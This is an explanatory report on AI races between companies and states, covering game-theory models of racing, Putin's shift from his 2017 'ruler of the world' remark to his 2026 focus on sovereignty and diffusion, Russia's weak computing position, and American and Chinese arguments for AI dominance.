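# AI races between companies and states: dominance, competitive pressure and the case for delay

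## What is an AI race?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or governments speed up their AI work because they expect to gain from being ahead of a rival. The idea entered public debate in the mid-2010s, at first mostly in connection with weapons. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers asked in an open letter whether humanity would start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Two years later Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Politicians and executives now use the term mainly for the rivalry over general-purpose AI between the United States and China, and between a handful of companies.

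Calling AI development a race can affect policy, because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to hurry and to resist rules that would slow its own companies. Whether the belief is sound depends on who is competing and what the winner would get.

### Three contests under one name

Companies compete for customers, investment and skilled staff. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes this contest as ordinary commerce, in which profit is the motive, revenue and market share are the best measures of success, and the leading companies are not building weapons. The last point is somewhat less clear-cut since OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Still, a company that comes second in such a market can have a very good business.

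States compete for economic and technological leadership. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the dominant view in American politics as a wish to keep a general technological advantage over China. It distinguishes this from a race to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two goals call for different policies, because a country can gain its advantage from diffusion, the spread of AI through its offices, factories and hospitals, without building the most advanced system itself.

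Armed forces compete for AI weapons and for military software, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which picks out people and objects in drone video. Experts disagree about whether this is a race. "There is no AI arms race," the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), though he warned that believing in one could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he pointed out that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget, and said the real contest is over which military manages to adopt the technology. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, by contrast, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

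Races between companies and races between states overlap in practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes games in which races broke out between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. In most games, the states raced by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. The games are evidence of how players expect governments to behave, which is weaker than evidence of what governments actually do, but the pattern explains why a commercial product launch so easily becomes a matter of national pride.

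As of October 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Prominent Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Some Chinese companies, like their American rivals, say they aim to build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Among states, the United States and China are well ahead of the rest. According to CEPA, the available measures are mixed but point to an American lead.

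### Is there a finishing line?

In a race, a large part of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a small difference in speed makes a large difference in reward. Two laboratories chasing the same patent are in a race, because the one that files a week late may get nothing for years of work. In ordinary competition, the reward varies with the quality of the product, so a town's second-best bakery sells somewhat less bread than the best one.

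An arms race, despite its name, has no finishing line. Each state builds weapons because the other does, and each wants a better position relative to its rival. Britain and Germany competed to build warships in this way from the late 1890s until 1914, and no particular ship would have ended the contest.

How people see the AI contest depends on what they expect from the technology. Developers release a better system every few months, and their rivals follow. People who expect this to continue see ordinary competition, or at worst an open-ended rivalry, while those who expect superintelligence believe that whoever reaches it first may settle the contest for good. Much of the disagreement about whether to slow down comes from these different expectations, and four terms help to clarify it.

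A *first-mover advantage* is a lasting benefit from reaching a capability or a market before others. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list the usual ones: market share, access to the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. They also liken AI development to a *winner-takes-all* contest, which is a stronger claim because it means that second place is worth little or nothing, rather than just being less profitable.

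A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that for AI to provide one militarily, it would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because gradual gains would give other states time to keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that nuclear-armed rivals could no longer credibly threaten to strike back. Better chatbots, or even a much richer economy, would not meet these conditions.

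Such a leap might come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and its AI doubles the pace of its research on reaching a certain level. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has done six months of work at the old pace. The leader is still three months ahead, but the gap between the two systems has doubled. If each new level brings a further speed-up, the gap keeps growing unless the follower can copy or steal the leader's results.

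### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who argue about AI races often use two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the examples below, two developers, A and B, can each be careful and test a system fully before releasing it, or be fast and skip some of the tests. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

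| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast, whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

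This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its name comes from a later story about two suspects who each do better by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, not their exact sizes. From best to worst for each player, the outcomes are exploiting a careful rival, mutual care, mutual haste, and being the only careful one. Trust does not help in a single round, because A gains by being fast even if A knows that B will be careful.

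Now let the two highest payoffs change places, so that mutual care is worth more than a hasty victory.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Game theorists call this the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is being careful or being fast. If both are careful or both are fast, neither gains by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are stable. Both sides prefer the careful outcome, but they may fail to reach it because each fears being the only careful one.

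With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. How much trust A needs depends heavily on the payoffs. If the value of mutual care rises from 4 to 10, a one in eight chance that B will be careful is enough. If that value stays at 4 but the payoff for being the only careful one falls from 1 to minus 10, A needs to be more than 92 percent sure that B will be careful.

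Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would overpower any military. A project to build it would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, threaten its own makers if they lost control of the system, and give enormous power to the few people who ran it. They argue that a state that understood all this would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as others did not. They conclude that an agreement could hold even if the checks on it were far from perfect, because states would be so much better off under mutual restraint than in a mutual race.

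That reasoning leaves out the danger of being the only side to hold back. If superintelligence does bring military dominance, that outcome is also a catastrophe, so each side needs more trust in the other before it will hold back. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the same problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), observing that a hunter who will starve without food today may chase the hare even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

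It is also not settled that an AI race is a stag hunt, because that depends on how bad the players think an accident would be compared with losing. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, find that states race when they fear a rival's victory more than losing control of the technology. As the fear of losing control grows, the race becomes a stag hunt, and if that fear grows far enough, each state prefers to stop whatever the other does. They also find cases that fit neither table, in which the leader would rather pause but the state behind sees an opportunity and keeps racing. A player who thinks the danger is small may see no dilemma. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two fast players do better than two careful ones, and only the risk that builds up over the whole race can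 reverse this.

The choice of model matters because it determines the remedy. In a stag hunt, the players need reassurance, since neither has a reason to break the bargain if it can see that the other is keeping it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to cheat even on a partner it trusts, so someone must change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever goes fast. Repetition can also help. Jervis notes that when the same players meet repeatedly with no known end, the prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble the stag hunt, because a player who cheats can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

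### The security dilemma

Fear can start a race even when nobody wants to dominate. In a *security dilemma*, one state's defensive measures make others feel less safe and provoke them to respond. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Germany had reason to feel threatened whatever the British intended, and when it built a large navy of its own, Britain felt threatened too.

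The problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive equipment from offensive equipment, and the two are hard to tell apart in AI. Software that finds security flaws helps its owners repair their own systems and break into other people's. Katzke and Futerman consider the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI nearly indistinguishable, so they expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on only superintelligence projects, because these would need very large data centres that other states could observe.

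### The claim that delay means defeat

People who say that AI developers should not slow down usually argue that whoever leads in AI will gain dominance, that rivals will not stop, and that delay therefore means defeat. Vice President JD Vance, quoted in Lawfare, warned that an American pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China). Companies make a similar argument about market share instead of national survival.

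"Delay" can mean anything from a few more months of testing before one company releases one product to an international moratorium, which halts a defined kind of development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A leader that is a year ahead could do the extra testing without losing first place. So the conclusion follows from the two previous claims only if the delay is long enough to lose the lead, and losing the lead is worse than the accidents that hurrying makes more likely.

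Katzke and Futerman use invented numbers to show how a government could accept an enormous danger on these grounds. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad whether China loses control or gains military dominance. A government that cares above all for its own survival will then build, because 10 is less than 20. But if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, the United States would have reason to wait.

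The chain of claims treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, so it leaves out the case in which both sides hold back. Jervis found the same gap in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. It concluded that building was better on balance, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

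## What did Putin say about AI and world power?

Vladimir Putin made his remark about ruling the world on 1 September 2017, the start of the Russian school year, during an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl that the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. Elections were approaching, and Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, suggested that Putin may have wanted to show that the Kremlin had not lost control of the young.

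The Kremlin's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) is an English transcript of Putin's opening remarks. He told the pupils that other countries had larger populations and more advanced technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he was talking about competitors, not enemies. He did not mention AI in these remarks, so the famous sentence reached English readers through news reports.

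*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quoted the translation by RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Russian word translated as "ruler" is *vlastelin*, which can also mean "lord" or "master", so some later reports have "master of the world".

The sentence is usually quoted without the remarks around it. Putin said that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were difficult to predict. He called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone (in GantNews's version, any particular "pair of hands") to win a monopoly. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. He also expected drones to fight future wars. Wang reports in *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence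 will rule the world* that Putin said a side that had lost its drones would have "no other choice but to surrender".

Putin's comparison with nuclear technology makes his promise to share AI narrower than it sounds. Russia builds nuclear power stations for other countries but does not give them nuclear weapons, and under a similar policy for AI it would keep the military uses to itself. If leading in AI made a country ruler of the world, sharing all of its AI technology would also mean giving up that position.

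### How the sentence travelled

Meyer complained within days that "more excitable outlets" had reported the remark as a plan for Russia to take over the world with AI. The technology magazine WIRED joked that Russian students had started the year with "tips on planetary domination", under a headline about a new global arms race between superpowers. CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* reprints the passage containing the joke.

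Elon Musk replied on Twitter on 4 September that competition between nations for superiority in AI was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. Meyer likened Putin's warning about monopoly to a fear that Musk shared with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of a sudden leap to superintelligence. But Putin did not describe anything like this, and the only route from AI to power in his reported remarks was drone warfare.

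In Washington, the sentence became evidence of Russia's intentions. The Congressional Research Service's report on AI and national security quoted it as an announcement that Russia would pursue the technology. Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary, says the phrase circulated in the world's media, Pentagon reports and think-tank papers for almost a decade. Musk had used it to warn against an AI race, but an official who read it as a Russian plan had a reason to join one.

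### From leadership to sovereignty

Two years later, on 10 October 2019, Putin signed Decree No. 490, which approved a national AI strategy up to 2030. *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that he also ordered annual progress reports and told the government to include money for AI in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030.

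Putin revised Russia's AI strategy in February 2024. According to Pogled.info, the new version added requirements for computing power and for "sovereign" generative models, which are Russian and do not depend on foreign suppliers. Wider use of AI was also an official goal before 2026. HSE, a Moscow university, reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko had said Putin wanted Russia to lead in using AI widely as well as in creating it. Chernyshenko was speaking at an earlier AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-owned bank Sberbank.

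By the AI Journey conference of November 2025, sovereignty had become Putin's main theme. Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025) quotes him saying that Russia could not permit "a critical dependence on systems controlled by others". He said that states as well as technology companies were now competing to develop language models. He wanted Russia to have a full set of its own generative AI technologies, controlled by Russian specialists, and a central headquarters to manage the industry. tportal's *Sami su si krivi*, a Croatian article that draws on Reuters, adds that he wanted AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles (about 137 billion dollars) to Russian GDP by 2030. He also said that the security and intelligence services should use only Russian models.

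In April 2026 he called officials and technology companies to the Kremlin to discuss the same programme. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to build and train foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on) without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. The meeting also tied AI more closely to defence.

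### The speech of November 2026

Putin returned to his Yaroslavl remark on 26 November 2026, when he spoke at AI Journey in Moscow alongside Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. According to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he recalled saying that a country that led in AI would become the master of the world, then said that the situation had changed dramatically. He said that having even the latest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable long-term development". To lead, he said, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems to work together well, and reorganise its management, production, economy and social sphere for that purpose.

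Most of the speech was about how Russia should do this. Putin proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and adding an action plan. According to the state news agency TASS, he wanted investors to put more money into finished AI products that companies could use immediately. He said companies should redesign their work around these products, because just automating existing procedures would gain them much less. He also hoped that AI would make up for Russia's shortage of workers. He said that as the technology spread, it would become a public good that was "pointless and impossible to monopolize", whereas in 2017 he had called a monopoly undesirable.

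He was less optimistic about foreign software. He said Russia must never again be in a situation where someone "presses a button and everything stops working", and recalled how foreign companies had left the country and abandoned the businesses that relied on them. He also worried that suppliers could secretly use their programs for their own ends, and that a model with foreign values could pass those values on to millions of users without their noticing. He wanted Russia to keep developing its own foundation models, train them on more digitised Russian material, and set its own requirements for their safety and behaviour. He also wanted phones sold in Russia to offer a "choice window" where users could pick a Russian model.

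He asked for regulation that would protect the state, businesses and critical infrastructure, but "without excessive restrictions", as Pravda.ru puts it. He said trying to block the technology would be futile, but he did want the authorities to define what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may not do without human supervision, and liability insurance to cover the agents' mistakes. He had reason to mention the dangers, since cyberattacks using AI had surged the previous month, which specialists were calling "black October".

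In Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), Putin says the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, that their commercial success is probably not guaranteed, and that banks should take this into account before lending. For the data centres Russia needs, he proposes partnerships between the state and private investors, and more nuclear power stations, both large and small.

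### The two arguments compared

Putin never set out either position as a formal argument, but both are easy to reconstruct. The argument of 2017 runs roughly as follows:

1. AI brings enormous opportunities and threats that are hard to foresee.
2. Whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
3. It would be bad for anyone to have a monopoly.
4. Russia should therefore try to be among the leaders, and share its knowledge if it succeeds.

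The argument of 2026 has different premises:

1. Having the newest AI does not guarantee superiority.
2. A country leads by reorganising its economy and government so that people and AI systems work well together.
3. A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it, or come under foreign influence through it.
4. Nobody can block the technology.
5. Russia should therefore spread AI through its economy, build its own models and avoid excessive bans.

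The second argument contradicts the first less than the headlines suggested. Putin denied that having the best AI is *enough* for superiority. He did not deny that a country might need it, or that leadership in his new, broader sense could still bring great power. He mostly changed what he meant by leading in AI. In the previous section's terms, he moved from the invention of AI to its diffusion through an economy.

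Putin's new aims partly conflict. A company that wants to adopt AI quickly will choose the best model it can get, which may well be American or Chinese. A rule favouring Russian models protects the company from being cut off but may leave it with a weaker product. According to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, a Czech Television report, even the state oil company Rosneft called it technically unfeasible to require that only Russian companies develop and train the models. Many Russian companies run the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers, according to the same report. This protects them from the "button", because a company can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it doesn't remove the foreign values that Putin worries about.

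Neither argument supports delay, whether through national restrictions or an international moratorium. In 2017 the reason to hurry was what the leader in AI would gain. By 2026 Putin was playing down that gain, but he had another reason to hurry, the danger of depending on whoever leads. A government can therefore stop believing that the winner takes all and still be unwilling to slow down.

### What Russia has to work with

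Russia's AI industry relied on foreign equipment long before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes how a Russian company with enough money could order more than 10,000 chips from Nvidia and have the vendor install them, or rent extra computing power from Google or Microsoft. Russia never made a serious effort to produce competitive AI chips itself. After February 2022, Western sanctions cut off the official supply, and many specialists left the country.

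Several reports estimate how far behind Russia now is in AI. Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* carries a December 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation. *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*, from the Slovak news agency SITA, cites figures from The Moscow Times. The Bulgarian article *Путин няма смартфон* cites figures from the Financial Times and Radio Free Europe.

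| Measure | Russia | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | 1.8 gigawatts | United States 50.4, China 30.9 | The Moscow Times, through SITA |
| AI chips bought | About 9,000 by Sberbank in three years of war | Nearly 500,000 by Microsoft in 2024 | Radio Free Europe, through *Путин няма смартфон* |
| Venture funding, 2024 | About $30 million for all Russian AI companies | Over $6 billion for OpenAI alone | Wall Street Journal, in Hindustan Times |
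| Stanford's ranking of national AI strength, 2025 | 28th of 36 countries | United States and China well ahead | Wall Street Journal, in Hindustan Times |

The capacity figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work, and SITA does not say where The Moscow Times got them. The chip figure originally came from an anonymous insider. But the gaps are so large that even big errors would not close them. If Russia had three times its reported data-centre capacity, the United States would still have about nine times as much as Russia.

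The war then destroyed some of Russia's computing capacity. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, plus one of Sberbank's and one serving the social network VKontakte. According to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, one of the Yandex sites housed two of the company's three supercomputers, including one that ranked 19th in the world. The Yandex and Sberbank sites together made up about 11 percent of national capacity, according to SITA. Yandex restored most of its cloud services within days, but sanctions will make its Nvidia chips hard to replace.

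Russia cannot easily solve these problems by making its own chips or adding data centres either. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian industry hopes to be able to produce 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The leading AI developers already use 3-nanometre chips. Electricity is short around Moscow, where many of the data centres are. The Moscow region was expected to add only 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*.

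Russian developers have some strengths. Главком's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, citing the New York Times, reports that Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, says the latest version of the bank's GigaChat model is close to the leading Chinese systems, though he is promoting his own product. At the end of 2025, the best Russian model ranked only 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare AI models, behind older versions of ChatGPT.

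### A new view of AI, or a smaller ambition?

Putin may have changed his position because of what he has learnt about AI, or because he is coming to terms with a race that Russia cannot lead. Pogled.info considers both explanations and expects that each is partly true.

There are good reasons to take the judgement at face value. Chinese companies give away strong models, so a country can now obtain capable AI without inventing it, and how it uses the AI matters more than it did in 2017. Russian companies know this from using Qwen and DeepSeek. Paul Scharre, who has no stake in Russia's reputation, takes a similar view of military AI. At an earlier conference, Chernyshenko was already citing Putin on the need for widespread application, so Putin did not invent the idea to explain away October's drone strikes.

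However, the new definition of leadership suits Russia well. It plays down chips and computing power, which Russia lacks, and makes room for nuclear energy, which Putin named as one of the country's main advantages in AI, according to Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*. Pogled.info raises the possibility that Moscow is redefining the race because it cannot outspend the American technology giants. Notizie.it quotes the Kremlin as conceding that Russia cannot compete with the leading American language models, though the Kremlin still counts Russia among five countries in the race.

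The second explanation better accounts for what Putin chose to emphasise and why he publicly withdrew such a famous claim. But his new opinion could still be correct even if it is convenient, and we can learn little from his reasons for holding it about whether leadership in AI brings dominance. He offered no real evidence for his 2017 prediction either.

His continued support for Russian foundation models is harder to explain on either account. If the newest models matter less than how people use them, Russia could save a lot of money by adapting Chinese ones. If he has accepted that Russia cannot win, he has even less reason to pay for its own. The policy makes sense mainly as insurance against the "button". A Russian model then only has to be good enough to keep banks, ministries and the army running if foreign suppliers leave again.

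## How do American and Chinese leaders argue for AI dominance?

The American and Chinese governments have both published their reasons for wanting to lead the world in AI. The American government calls its goal dominance. Chinese officials prefer phrases such as "first-mover advantage" and "world-leading levels", and President Xi Jinping now talks more about sharing AI with poorer countries.

### The American plan

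The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, who then advised him on AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. They claimed that the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications, would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

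Security and growth are the most familiar reasons. When the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Sacks said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The three officials also promised an industrial revolution, with new drugs, materials and well-paid jobs.

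American leaders also wanted their country's technology to become the "gold standard" worldwide, and warned that countries unable to buy it would turn to America's rivals. They wanted open models, which anyone can download and modify, to be based on American values, and told officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

The officials compared all this to the space race, which America won by landing people on the moon. An ecosystem has no such endpoint, because it can always get bigger. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected that Americans would find it hard to say when they had won if they didn't know where the race was going. Vivek Chilukuri raises a different problem in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an edition of the plan with comments by staff at CNAS, another think tank. He agrees that the United States should extend its lead,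 but he thinks that calling for "dominance" in public makes allies nervous about depending on American technology. Putin's fear of the "button" is an extreme version of the same worry.

Much of the plan is about using AI rather than inventing it. The White House wrote that slow adoption was often the bottleneck, especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, and it called for a "try-first" culture. It also wanted the government to test the most advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It argued that because America was ahead, the dangers in American models would probably show which capabilities its adversaries would have later. This early warning is only useful if the government acts on it before the others catch up.

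### Trump's case against slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month he said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

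Trump's remarks go further than the Action Plan. By the plan's reasoning, a bigger AI ecosystem brings bigger benefits, so the country with the second-biggest one would still gain a lot. Trump described a winner-takes-all race but, like Putin in 2017, did not explain why the country that came first would take everything.

Trump accepts some precautions. In a July interview, he said that AI needed guard rails but that "you want to do as little as possible" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On 29 September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Its text left open the possibility of making these steps law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He objects most firmly to international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November,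 he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

At that summit Trump also called America the world leader in superintelligence. He insists on calling AI in general "super intelligence", as Kinnard (2026) notes in *'We can't stifle it'*. He told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. So his boast does not mean that the United States has built, or has officially decided to build, superintelligence in the usual sense.

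Trump often says that America is "leading by a lot". With a large lead, America could delay briefly and stay ahead, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Asked about cooperating with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" His view of the dangers probably explains his opposition to a delay better than the race does. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him calling the warnings "a hoax" and promising that robots will not take over the world, and someone who believes that has little reason to delay even without a rival.

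### The Chinese case

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, six weeks before Putin's remark. The plan's reasoning, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), closely resembles that of the later American plan. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. It argued that the major developed countries were already using AI to strengthen their economies and protect their security, so China had to seize the initiative and build a "first-mover advantage".

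China's State Council set three deadlines in its 2017 AI plan. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. By then its core AI industry was supposed to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about 150 billion dollars at the 2017 exchange rate. The State Council admitted that China still lagged in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

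Many of the Chinese State Council's reasons for developing AI were domestic. It hoped that AI would help with an ageing population, pollution and health care. It also expected AI to detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and so help maintain "social stability". Americans who fear the spread of Chinese values through AI can cite this passage. The State Council also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and planned laws, ethical norms and security assessments for it.

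*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes how China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before officials set any targets, so the government did not start the industry.

The Chinese government's main AI policy is now the "AI Plus" initiative of 2025. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the initiative is meant to bring AI into every industry. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

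To foreign audiences, Xi presents China as the country that shares AI. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reported in the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities. At a BRICS summit, he also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

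These offers could benefit the countries that accept them, and would also benefit China. A ministry that builds its services on free Chinese models comes to depend on Chinese technology, much as the White House wants other countries to depend on America's. Xi can therefore gain influence over standards without using the word "dominance".

Some of the two governments' reasons for seeking AI dominance justify more urgency than others. A country can grow its economy by adopting AI developed elsewhere. Starting early does help a country set standards, because customers who have built on one system are reluctant to switch, and promote its values, because values spread with the models people use. But a few months of extra testing would rarely determine whose standards or values prevail. A short delay could be disastrous only for military reasons, and only if AI brings a sudden leap in power.

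### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Many Americans fear such a leap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He thought the survival of the free world was at stake. Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built "powerful AI" first. These predictions about what China might do or gain are not evidence that its government is already in the race.

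There is some evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about the technology, also believes Chinese developers are trying to build the same thing as American ones.

Most of the China specialists in Transformer's article doubt that the Chinese government shares this goal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Chinese developers are instead racing to make AI cheaper to run, get more people to use it and build it into physical products. Graham Webster of Stanford rarely finds in China the "epic, messianic narrative"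 that Americans attach to AGI. The AI Plus policy does not mention AGI, and China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

Some leading Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to it. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao believe that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

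The strongest evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's AI chips together, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Officials could leave a secret goal out of a policy document more easily than they could hide an enormous data centre. Transformer's comparison of investments is less convincing. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, but leaves out Alibaba's far bigger investment plan. Even that plan is small compared with the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending on data centres.

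China may also have chosen a strategy of wide adoption because of the resources it has. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says the strategy suits a country with strong industry but fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is why China chose it, the government could change course once it had more chips, or once an American superintelligence seemed close.

This evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants wide adoption of AI for now, while some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. That weakens the claim that an American pause would let a Chinese state project win the race, but a Chinese company could still win it.

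### How the race story reached Washington

According to Transformer, China's 2017 AI plan alarmed American officials and defence companies, and technology executives soon found it useful to promote the idea of an AI race with China. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data and warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China.

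In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the armed forces. The investor Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance.

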